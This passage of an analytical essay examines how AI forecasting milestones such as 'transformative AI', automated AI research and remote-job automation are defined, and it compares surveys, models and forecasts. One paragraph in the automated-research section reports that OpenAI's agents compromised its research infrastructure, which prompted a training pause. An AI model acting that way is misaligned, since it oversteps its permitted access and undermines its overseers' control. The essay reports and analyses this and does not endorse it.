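The three grades show how a milestone can become easier to reach while keeping its name. Before Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, "transformative AI" usually meant AI with effects like those of the industrial revolution. In their scheme, the unmodified term means AI with effects like those of electricity. They argued that the milder grade was a more acceptable basis for discussing large effects, because many people thought radical transformation was hundreds or thousands of years away, or impossible. They lowered the bar openly and kept a separate name for the higher one. Their definitions also refer to AI with the "potential" for such change, which moves the milestone from actual transformation toward the capability to cause it.

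Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote an even looser definition from 2018, in which Horowitz used the term for AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. Any general-purpose chatbot now meets that definition.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, later defined transformative AI as AI that causes "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". The group uses the agricultural and industrial revolutions as loose benchmarks, but its definition doesn't require a change of that size, and the internet could plausibly qualify. The irreversibility condition excludes little. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that even the QWERTY keyboard layout is locked in, though its effects are clearly too small to meet the definition.

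The word "causes" makes transformation itself the milestone, but Convergence Analysis notes that forecasts in the literature are mostly about when people will develop transformative AI, not when it will transform society. The group suggests that the threshold may lie around what Google DeepMind calls "competent AGI", which performs better than at least half of skilled adults. This threshold is based on capability rather than effects, and it is much lower than the top-expert level that other forecasters use.

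### Versions that raised it

Economists have mostly raised the bar. The draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues restates Karnofsky's definition but adds that the transition must take much less time than the earlier revolutions did. An AI-driven transition lasting a century could therefore meet his definition but not theirs. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) announced a statement by economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, that describes a larger change as well as a faster one. According to McKendrick (2026), it warns of a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". The signatories write that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years and "could" have this effect, which is a much weaker claim than a median date.

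Others set numerical thresholds. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention one proposed marker of at least 30% economic growth a year, about ten times the average of the industrial era, which they take from Tom Davidson's 2021 Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth. At 30% a year an economy doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. This marker is easier to check than "comparable to the industrial revolution" but would miss a transformation that didn't appear in economic output, such as permanent rule by an AI-backed dictatorship. The threshold may also be reached late. Growth built up slowly during the industrial revolution, so a growth threshold would have dated that revolution well after Muehlhauser's 1810.

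*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025) sets a lower threshold. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarizes it, the agenda defines transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of *total factor productivity* to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labor and capital don't explain. In the US it has recently grown by about 1% a year, so the threshold would be roughly 3% to 5% a year. That is far less than 30% growth, but the increase would still be much larger than the roughly 0.65 of a percentage point that the information technology boom added in the late 1990s.

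A third definition from economists, in a December 2025 essay collection quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), is narrower than Karnofsky's. It requires an economic transformation comparable to the industrial revolution but much faster, and it describes the systems as having "intelligence surpassing the most capable humans across multiple fields". A weapon or a specialized scientific tool could therefore cause the transformation without qualifying.

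### Versions that moved the target to capability

Forecasters who extrapolate trends in technology need a milestone that a trend can reach, and society's response is hard to extrapolate. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", also for Open Philanthropy, linked the two by defining transformative AI as software that would speed up world economic growth tenfold if people used it wherever it was profitable. The report then estimated when it would become affordable to train such a model, using the brain and other biological systems as guides to the computing power needed. This definition requires as large a change as Karnofsky's, but the forecast is for when the model could be trained, whether or not people then deploy it widely. Convergence Analysis quotes a similar definition from Epoch AI, under which transformative AI would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution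 "if deployed widely".

Other definitions specify only what AI can do, without the size of the change it causes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines transformative AI as a set of algorithms that let unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, and so automate all labor "if implemented". This is a much higher bar than Karnofsky's second test, which covers about half of the world's work.

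Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe a 2025 conference at which they told economists to assume that transformative AI existed and work out its effects. Their example was the "country of geniuses in a data center", a description of "powerful AI" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. This exercise needs a definition based on capability, because a definition based on effects would have assumed what the economists were asked to work out. Participants expected different effects. Ben Jones, for example, argued that experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the pace of innovation even with unlimited AI intelligence.

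### Whether the charge holds

Karnofsky chose a milestone that is mostly easier to reach than AGI, and he said openly that its breadth affected his view of the timing. Still, it would be unfair to accuse him of choosing an easy milestone. He wrote in 2016, before most of the forecasts that put advanced AI only a few years away, and his own estimate was modest. His main reason also didn't depend on when such AI would arrive. He thought a funder that wants to affect the most important events should care more about how much an AI changes the world than about whether it resembles a person.

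This reply works for the original definition but not for everyone who uses the term today. A writer in 2026 who forecasts "transformative AI" may mean an AI as important as electricity, growth of 30% a year, or a model that can do all cognitive work, and the 2016 wording doesn't determine which. Several AI policy writers have lowered the bar, while most of the economists have raised it or added conditions. The loosest definitions also came without forecast dates. To make their case, critics would need to find a forecaster who gives an early date for a loose definition but describes the consequences of a strict one.

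A better objection to the term is that it can make forecasts of capabilities look like forecasts of effects. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, uses it for AI that masters all the cognitive work humans can do. He then writes that a growing number of researchers and industry figures predict transformative AI within years. His examples include Amodei, who was forecasting "powerful AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was forecasting superintelligence. Both were predicting capabilities, but a reader who knows the 2016 definition would think they were predicting a new industrial revolution within a few years. The difference matters because many economists doubt that the capability would reliably bring the transformation soon afterward.

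### Whether capable AI would bring transformation

The best evidence on what forecasters expect comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with a record of high accuracy, and 401 members of the public. They described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and told respondents that these concerned capability, not adoption. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, cuts years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could exercise it as cheaply and reliably as humans.

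This scenario is close to Karnofsky's second test. Economists gave it a 14% chance on average, compared with 47% for a moderate scenario and 39% for a slow one. Respondents also forecast US economic growth overall and on the assumption that rapid progress happens:

| Group | Expected yearly growth, 2045–2049 | Growth in 2025–2029 with rapid progress | Growth in 2045–2049 with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
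| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI company and policy staff | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Accurate forecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The figures for 2025–2029 are a weak test, because AI that arrived in 2030 could not have raised growth before then. The later figures allow about fifteen years for adoption, and no group's median comes near 30%. In the rapid scenario, economists' median forecast for total factor productivity growth in 2050 is 2.5%, also below the threshold of three to five times the historical average. The typical economist in this survey therefore sees a real chance that AI will pass something like Karnofsky's second test by 2030, but doesn't expect such AI to be transformative by the growth-based definitions.

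Karger and colleagues also found that most of the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 came from each person's own uncertainty. Disagreement about what AI would do to growth within a given scenario accounted for 16% of the total variation, and disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.3%. In a later survey, respondents gave rapid progress a higher probability, but their economic forecasts hardly differed.

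These medians don't rule out a transformation. Respondents saw historical growth rates on screen as they answered, which may have anchored their forecasts. Some could also seem to disagree about economics when they had only pictured the scenario differently. Some AI specialists forecast growth above 10%. The economists most often justified modest forecasts by pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. AI could spread faster, and the survey closed months before OpenAI released Astra.

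An economic model shows why widespread automation might produce less growth than people expect. In Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, tasks complement each other, so output depends heavily on the tasks that machines can't do. Suppose, as a simplification of their model, that AI takes over a share *a* of all work at no cost and every displaced worker moves to the remaining tasks. With their value for how easily one task can substitute for another, output rises to

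1 / (1 − *a*)²

times its former level. The growth rate then depends on how quickly the change happens:

| Share of work AI takes over | Final output | Growth a year if it takes 10 years | Growth a year if it takes 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 times | 2% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 4 times | 15% | 3% |
| 90% | 100 times | 58% | 10% |

AI that did half of all work, roughly the amount in Karnofsky's second test, would quadruple output and then stop adding to it. For growth to reach 30% a year, the whole change would have to take about five years. The real gain could be smaller, because AI costs money and displaced workers take time to find jobs, or larger, because AI could speed up research and the economy could build more machines. The result also depends on tasks being hard to substitute for one another. Estimates of this differ, and if substitution were easy, free AI labor in some tasks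 could raise output without limit.

Full automation removes the limit. *The Economics of p(doom)* argues that if machines did every task, output could grow about as fast as computing power, which has historically grown 20% to 30% a year. By this reasoning, Davidson's threshold is a much better fit for AI that can do all work than for AI that can do most of it.

Korinek and colleagues use the full model to compare three scenarios for 2030, without assigning probabilities to them. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and growth reaches 15% a year. They call these effects transformative, although Davidson's threshold is twice as high. The model leaves out advances in robotics and allows AI research only a small effect on growth, which they describe as a likely lower bound.

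Recent data can't yet show which path the economy is on. Syverson (2026) notes that the rise in US productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% a year began when AI investment was still small, although AI may be contributing now. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* finds the signal too weak to conclude that the US has entered a period of high growth, especially in total factor productivity. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, almost all the divergence comes after 2027, so the lack of a clear signal today is consistent with either a modest path or the start of an extreme one.

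## "Automated AI research", a milestone chosen for what may follow

AI companies can use a new system in their own research as soon as it works, without waiting for customers, factories or regulators. Some forecasters therefore care less about when AI will transform the economy than about when it will take over AI research. That work is narrow, mostly writing software and running experiments on computers, so an AI could do all of it and still be unable to run a hospital. These forecasters choose this milestone because they expect much broader abilities to follow soon afterward. Critics say forecasters leave out this kind of link between a milestone and what follows it.

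The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027* and includes Kokotajlo. The group gives separate dates for the narrow milestone and the broad one.

### The milestones

The AI Futures Project uses three milestones. OpenAI has set itself two goals that sound similar.

| Milestone | Set by | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Research intern | OpenAI | AI carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |
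| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI | AI advances deep learning and alignment research under human supervision |
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI Futures Project | The leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI Futures Project | Roughly, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI |
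| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI Futures Project | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

AC and SAR both depend on whether a company would choose AI alone over people alone, so either could arrive without anyone being fired. A company whose engineers could do very little without AI might already choose AI alone, even if a few programs still needed a person. Under the literal definitions, AC could therefore arrive before AI can do every coding task, and SAR could arrive while the best research teams still combined people and AI. The project's forecasting model uses a stricter definition of AC, which requires AI alone to be able to do the full range of coding work.

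The project has described TED-AI in several ways. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the wording in the table. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) described it both as AI that can automate all white-collar work and as AI better than top experts at "virtually all tasks". Because the last description omits the word "cognitive", it would also cover physical work such as plumbing. The project probably means the same thing each time, but someone who read only one description could picture a different system.

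OpenAI's "automated AI researcher" is easy to confuse with SAR. A system that could replace the world's best researchers could presumably also work under supervision, so by the nesting rule OpenAI's milestone should arrive no later than SAR. OpenAI aims to reach its milestone by March 2028, so anyone who expects SAR in 2027 should expect OpenAI or a rival to reach it before then.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the "research intern" goal it set the previous fall. Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and judged the result itself, and that the evidence was mostly about spending and volume. The definition also doesn't set a required success rate. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight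 hours needed at least one human intervention. The definition allows for this with the phrase "under human direction", so OpenAI may well have met it, but it doesn't require much independence.

### From "superhuman coder" to Automated Coder

*AI 2027* forecast a "superhuman coder" rather than AC. With 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 copies of this AI for every research engineer it had, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Any company with such a system would rather lose its engineers than the AI, but a company might make the same choice with a much weaker system. Eli Lifland, who worked on both forecasts, calls the superhuman coder "similar but somewhat stronger", so the project lowered the bar modestly by moving to AC.

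In December 2025 the project published a new model that, despite the easier definition, put full coding automation about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. By the nesting rule, an easier definition can't cause a delay, so changes to the model account for all of it and probably a little more. A forecaster trying to make AI look close probably wouldn't have replaced the old model with this one.

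Readers noticed the delay far more than the change in definition. In the AI Futures Project's comment section, one reader said they trusted the authors less after the move from 2027 to 2031. Another asked what had become of the scenario's predictions for January 2027. Kokotajlo replied that the authors' medians were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario, with his at 2028 and Lifland's in the early 2030s. Lifland has since said that the old model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder when his own median was 2030, and that the later date now looks more accurate.

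The definition of AC has stayed the same since December 2025, but the measurable proxy for it has changed. At first the project estimated when AC would arrive using *time horizon*, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kokotajlo thought AC would require 80% success on tasks that take three years. Lifland used the same definition of AC but put the figure at 125 years, about forty times as long.

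In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he required for AC from three years to one, because Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, which was his new estimate, the cut alone moves his forecast for AC about six months earlier. Lowering the requirement is right if an AI with a short time horizon turns out to be more useful than expected. A critic could still call this lowering the bar, but Kokotajlo announced the change and his reason for it.

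By August the group had a different favorite measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. They preferred *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Their simple version of the method assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If the uplift is *u* today and will be *U* when AC arrives, and the doubling time is *D*, then

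time until AC = *D* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The formula gives 21 months, or about May 2028. The answer depends heavily on today's uplift:

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, from a METR experiment | Spring 2030 |
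| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Average answer in an Anthropic staff survey | Fall 2027 |

Nobody knows today's uplift precisely, and this uncertainty shifts the forecast date by more than two and a half years. METR tried to measure the uplift by having developers do some tasks with AI and some without. METR (2026) thinks the results are too low, mainly because more and more developers refused to join a study in which they might have to work without AI.

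### The forecasts of 2026

Between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. The August update made little difference. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030, but he thought that was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

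The November change was much larger. All the authors now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, gave SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9,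 and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues conclude from this that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is about what 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 gives. Their own model, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, had put the chance of so large an effect by November at under 4%. They then estimated the date of SAR in several ways:

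| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's judgment about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that comes with each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
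| Run the full model, keeping only futures that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. Most of them rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic has disclosed about itself, so an error in either would affect several rows. METR also says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other developers. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't check the 80% figure used to estimate the acceleration caused by AI from the observed acceleration.

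Every November forecast also assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI down. The project was vague about this until August, when it admitted that some authors had been allowing for slowdowns while others had not, and decided to forecast what would happen at the fastest technically feasible pace. This assumption makes the milestone easier to reach than it will be in reality if a slowdown is possible. Someone who gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 on this condition, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, should give it a 49% chance overall. The authors want such a slowdown and urge companies to pause.

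It is unclear what would count as substantial. OpenAI suspended one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted Astra to higher-security environments. The computing power used for experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

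### AI's share of research tasks

The case for forecasting automated AI research rests on four claims:

- AI will be able to do the work of AI researchers.
- Once it does, AI will improve faster.
- Limited computing power and slow experiments won't stop the acceleration.
- AI that is superhuman at AI research will soon lead to AI that is superhuman at nearly everything.

OpenAI has published the most detailed evidence on whether AI can do AI research. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

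If the odds of success kept doubling every seven months, agents would complete 95% of such tasks by about the middle of 2028. But this projection rests on two data points and covers only short tasks that researchers chose to delegate. People tend to delegate what they think an agent can do, so the success rate can overstate agents' ability. They also delegate harder tasks as agents improve, so it can understate progress. In September, OpenAI reported that high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what its agents produced.

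A task share is also a poor measure of how close a company is to SAR. Suppose every research project needs all its tasks done one after another, and AI does a share *a* of the work instantly while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1 / (1 − *a*) times as fast, which is a little under twice as fast at 46% and 20 times as fast at 95%. But even at 95%, a company that dismissed its researchers might have no one able to do the remaining 5%, which could include deciding what to work on. In that case SAR would not have arrived, despite the speedup. In practice people and AI can work around each other's gaps, so the real relationship is looser than in this example.

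The tasks AI does best are also unrepresentative. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's standard software tasks, AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, but two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies. METR's finding about Anthropic also concerns progress on well-specified tasks. Halstead cites preliminary evidence that Anthropic's Opus 5 matches human experts in research judgment, which many people expect to be the hardest part to automate, but that evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers.

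A better proxy for the milestone would be to ask people to make the choice that defines it. OpenAI came close in November, when it asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using the latest AI rather than GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. SAR would correspond to being willing to give up the whole team. However, the answer understates how far the company has come, because the survey compared the latest AI with an older one, while AC and SAR compare AI with no AI.

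### From more work to faster progress

AI can do more of the research work without improving faster, because a company can spend more on agents and write more code without learning more. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up from about $600 in mid-August, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. These figures measure cost. In September OpenAI also reported that its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research "output", but the figure counts the time agents run, whether or not they make progress.

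Code is a little closer to research. Anthropic has reported producing eight times as much code as before. In a METR (2026) note, Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated what that might mean for a researcher's total output, although others at METR disagree with the assumptions. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and coding and other work can partly substitute for each other to the degree a standard model assumes, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. One reader objected that other work may be a strict bottleneck. Engineers might test more ideas in code because testing has become easier, but find good ones about as often as before.

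People's estimates of how much AI helps them at work vary widely. In a survey that METR (2026) reported in May, technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and made them 3 times as fast. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated their gains. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported that AI made them 12 times as fast.

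Tadepalli tests such claims by asking what they would imply. If AI made every Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing AI. One person working seven times as fast is worth far more than seven people, who get in each other's way. The figures fit a rule that squares the speed-up, so a sevenfold speed-up is worth 49 times the headcount. Choosing AI over 98% of the researchers is very close to the choice that defines SAR, which even the November forecasters place some months away. By the same rule, the answers from OpenAI's researchers imply a speed-up of about 1.3. That is probably too low because of the older baseline, but it is still far from 12.

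The capability index METR used avoids these problems because it measures the models the research produces rather than the work that goes into it. However, METR had inside access to only one company for this study, and others may not have sped up as much. Tadepalli finds that Google DeepMind's published results on how far AI automates its research are closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic.

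The findings from Anthropic and Google DeepMind could each be right about their own company. But if AI's help were already decisive, Google DeepMind should have fallen behind rivals with stronger internal models. Tadepalli notes that Google DeepMind has instead caught up on public benchmarks, and treats this as evidence against a large effect so far.

Anthropic's safety policy has a milestone based on speed, which is met when progress, plausibly because of AI, runs twice as fast as the company's best sustained rate before AI helped much (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic said in November that it might imminently meet this milestone. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its Anthropic study, thinks the company already has. A milestone based on speed has an advantage over SAR, because dangerous acceleration could come while companies still need their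 researchers. METR (2026) had faulted an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility.

### Computing power and experiments

Researchers need computing power to train models and test ideas, and AI can't quickly produce more of it. If experiments limit the pace of research, extra researchers, human or AI, will spend much of their time waiting. OpenAI itself warns that the work AI does worst will become the bottleneck, and that computing power may matter more as other limits disappear.

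Cotra calculates how much AI must be contributing if METR is right. Progress comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better methods, which let a company get more from the same computing power. If each normally accounts for half of progress and training runs grow at their usual pace, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

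Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. In a simple model that weights them equally, the rate of discovery depends on the square root of each. If experiments stay on trend, labor has to grow by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of two to three times takes four to nine times the labor. Discoveries also get harder as they accumulate, which raises the figure, and Cotra settles on roughly ten. Cotra notes that this closely matches the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported.

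Tadepalli doubts the assumption that computing power for experiments stayed on trend. A company whose researchers become much more productive ought to give them more computing power, and METR did not rule out that Anthropic had done so. In Cotra's simple model, doubling the computing power available for experiments would halve the required labor multiplier, from 4–9x to 2–4.5x. The observed acceleration would be the same, but less of it would be due to AI, and it would be less likely to reinforce itself, because a company can't keep doubling its computing power at will.

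The *AI 2027* team replied to an earlier version of this objection by pointing out that better researchers also waste less computing power. By their account, as given in Scene Wiki's copy of a post from the blog Astral Codex Ten, better methods have supplied about half of AI's growth since 2020. If computing power stopped growing and methods improved ten times as fast, AI would still improve five times as fast as now. A fixed supply of computers therefore doesn't rule out rapid progress, but the argument assumes that methods can improve ten times as fast without more experiments, which is the point in dispute.

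METR's report gives the argument some direct support. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of the report's central conclusions is that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That finding covers about a year at one company, and much of the evidence is redacted. A limit that takes effect only at five or ten times the old pace would not have shown up yet.

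### From AI research to everything else

Automated AI research matters as a milestone because of what may follow, such as AI taking over the world or replacing most office workers, but those outcomes need much more than skill at AI research. In *AI 2027*, coding automation leads to superintelligence in about a year, because AIs that are better at research build still better ones. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland was asked when the scenario reaches superhuman AI. He first checked which kind was meant, since the date depends on the milestone.

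Tadepalli calls this last link the real crux. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often accept that AI will automate AI research, but doubt that this would quickly produce AI that is good at law, management or biology, because those skills may need data that a company can't generate on its own computers. The METR report gives them no reason to change their minds, since its evidence concerns progress toward automating AI research and not what happens afterward.

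The forecasters have reasons for expecting a short lag. A superhuman AI researcher could work on the problem that holds back broader ability, by finding ways to learn a new field from less data. Lifland also expects AI to speed up chip design and manufacture, an effect the project's model leaves out. But in August the group added to its model the time companies need to train a new system before they can benefit from a better method, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. Halstead also added a one-in-four chance that unknown delays would stretch the period from AC to TED-AI to at least six months.

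These adjustments are judgments, and the November forecast depends heavily on them. TED-AI would presumably also qualify as SAR, so if SAR has an 80% chance of arriving before 2028 and TED-AI has a 35–65% chance, TED-AI arrives before 2028 in 44–81% of the futures where SAR does. SAR would arrive sometime in 2027, so for both to arrive before 2028, the lag between them could be no longer than a few months to a year. A forecaster who accepted every number about Anthropic but expected a ten-year lag would agree with the SAR forecast but give TED-AI a very small chance of arriving before 2028.

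The project dates both the easier milestone and the harder one and explains how they are connected, so it can't fairly be accused of passing off the easier one as the harder. That accusation does fit anyone who cites the doubling of Anthropic's pace, or OpenAI's 46%, as if it were a forecast of superintelligence. Even the title of the November update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, blurs the steps. It is a claim about what follows SAR, while the text gives TED-AI, at the cautious end, a 35% chance of arriving that year.

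## "A share of remote jobs automated", a milestone that leaves out physical work

Some forecasters ask about the automation of jobs that people do entirely through a computer. This range is much wider than AI research alone but excludes physical work. Because the jobs already exist, forecasters can list them without first defining "general intelligence".

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from *AI Timelines*, a written debate that Habryka hosted on the LessWrong forum in 2023 between Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. Habryka asked them when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Erdil also gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years.

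All three returned to the subject in early 2025. Erdil cut his 40 years to 30, partly because AI companies' revenue was growing much faster than he had expected. In 2023 he had pictured a single company earning perhaps $30 billion a year after a decade, but by 2025 OpenAI was on track to reach that in 2026. He didn't cut further because AI's ability to stay coherent over long tasks had only followed its earlier trend. Cotra's timeline had become "substantially shorter" because AI had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as Cotra expected. The new timeline was close to the one held by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who placed himself at the geometric mean of Cotra's and Kokotajlo's 2023 views, which comes to about seven years. Kokotajlo kept his median of 2027, though he now gave it as a date for AGI.

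Their latest views mostly concern similar milestones. In November 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave TED-AI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. TED-AI could do practically every remote job, so by the nesting rule Kokotajlo should give at least the same chance that AI will be able to do 99% of remote jobs by then. In 2023 he put that chance at about 50% for roughly the same date. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is now 2045, according to Ord's essay. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI could sustain itself without people. Cotra considers this nearly imminent, but that doesn't convert into a date for remote jobs.

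### One question, three answers

Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil answered the same question, so the definition can't explain why their medians differed by a factor of ten. Cotra gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to replace people in 99% of remote jobs within three or four years. She thought language models were poor at learning unfamiliar skills from a few examples and failed too easily on unusual inputs. Kokotajlo agreed that these were weaknesses but expected a few years of tinkering to get around them. Erdil gave even odds that forecasting models based on growth in computing power captured most of what mattered. If they did, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra, but if not, he saw no other clear route to AGI and defaulted to much longer timelines.

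An ambiguous definition also affected a forecast in another part of the debate. Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in six stages and asked the others how likely "AGI by 2027" would be as each stage came true. Erdil said 30% after the fourth stage and 95% after the fifth, in which AI "is basically doing all the work by itself". He took this to mean all the work of running an AI company. Cotra thought it could mean only the research, and Erdil replied that in that case he might raise his 30% slightly or not at all.

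Cotra and Erdil also disagreed about how much the choice of milestone matters. Erdil expected AI to meet some tests for AGI while still failing others, so that it might pass for human in casual conversation but be unable to do an ordinary job. Cotra expected AI to reach all the plausible versions of "AGI" within a few years of one another, whenever the first one came. Switching milestones therefore changes the forecast date much more on Erdil's view than on Cotra's.

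### What the question leaves open

"Be able to replace" describes a capability. Cotra made this explicit by counting AI replacements whether or not companies had put them to work. AI would actually replace the workers later. Erdil thought even perfect digital copies of a productive person would take a few years, and perhaps a decade, to transform the economy, because people wouldn't start using them immediately.

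Which jobs count is less clear. Habryka asked about current *fully remote* jobs, but the participants also spoke of *remotable* jobs, which people could do remotely. An accountant who commutes to an office has a remotable job that isn't fully remote. Remotable jobs are more numerous and may include harder ones, so the two versions of the milestone could be reached at different dates.

The word "current" fixes the list of jobs at 2023. Without it, the list would change as people left automated jobs for new ones. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, argue that the fixed list may matter less for AI than for older machines. Electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the jobs those people took next. An AI that could do all of today's remote work would probably have general enough skills to learn the new jobs too.

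The question sets no limit on cost, so an AI that did an accountant's job for $1,000 an hour would arguably count, although no employer would use it.

Forecasters also choose different cut-offs. Patel uses 95% of white-collar work, and when Erdil revised his date in 2025 he spoke of the "complete" automation of remotable jobs. A simple model gives a sense of the difference. Suppose that AI can do a share *p* of the jobs, and that the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), double every *D* years. The time needed to get from a share *p* to a higher share *q* is then

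*D* × log₂[ *q*(1 − *p*) / *p*(1 − *q*) ].

Going from 90% to 95% takes about 1.1 doublings of the odds, and going from 95% to 99% takes another 2.4. If the odds double every year, a forecaster who uses 90% will give a date about three and a half years earlier than one who uses 99%, even if they agree about everything else. In this model AI never reaches 100%, so "all remote jobs" is a poor milestone unless the forecaster allows some exceptions.

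### One job with ten tasks

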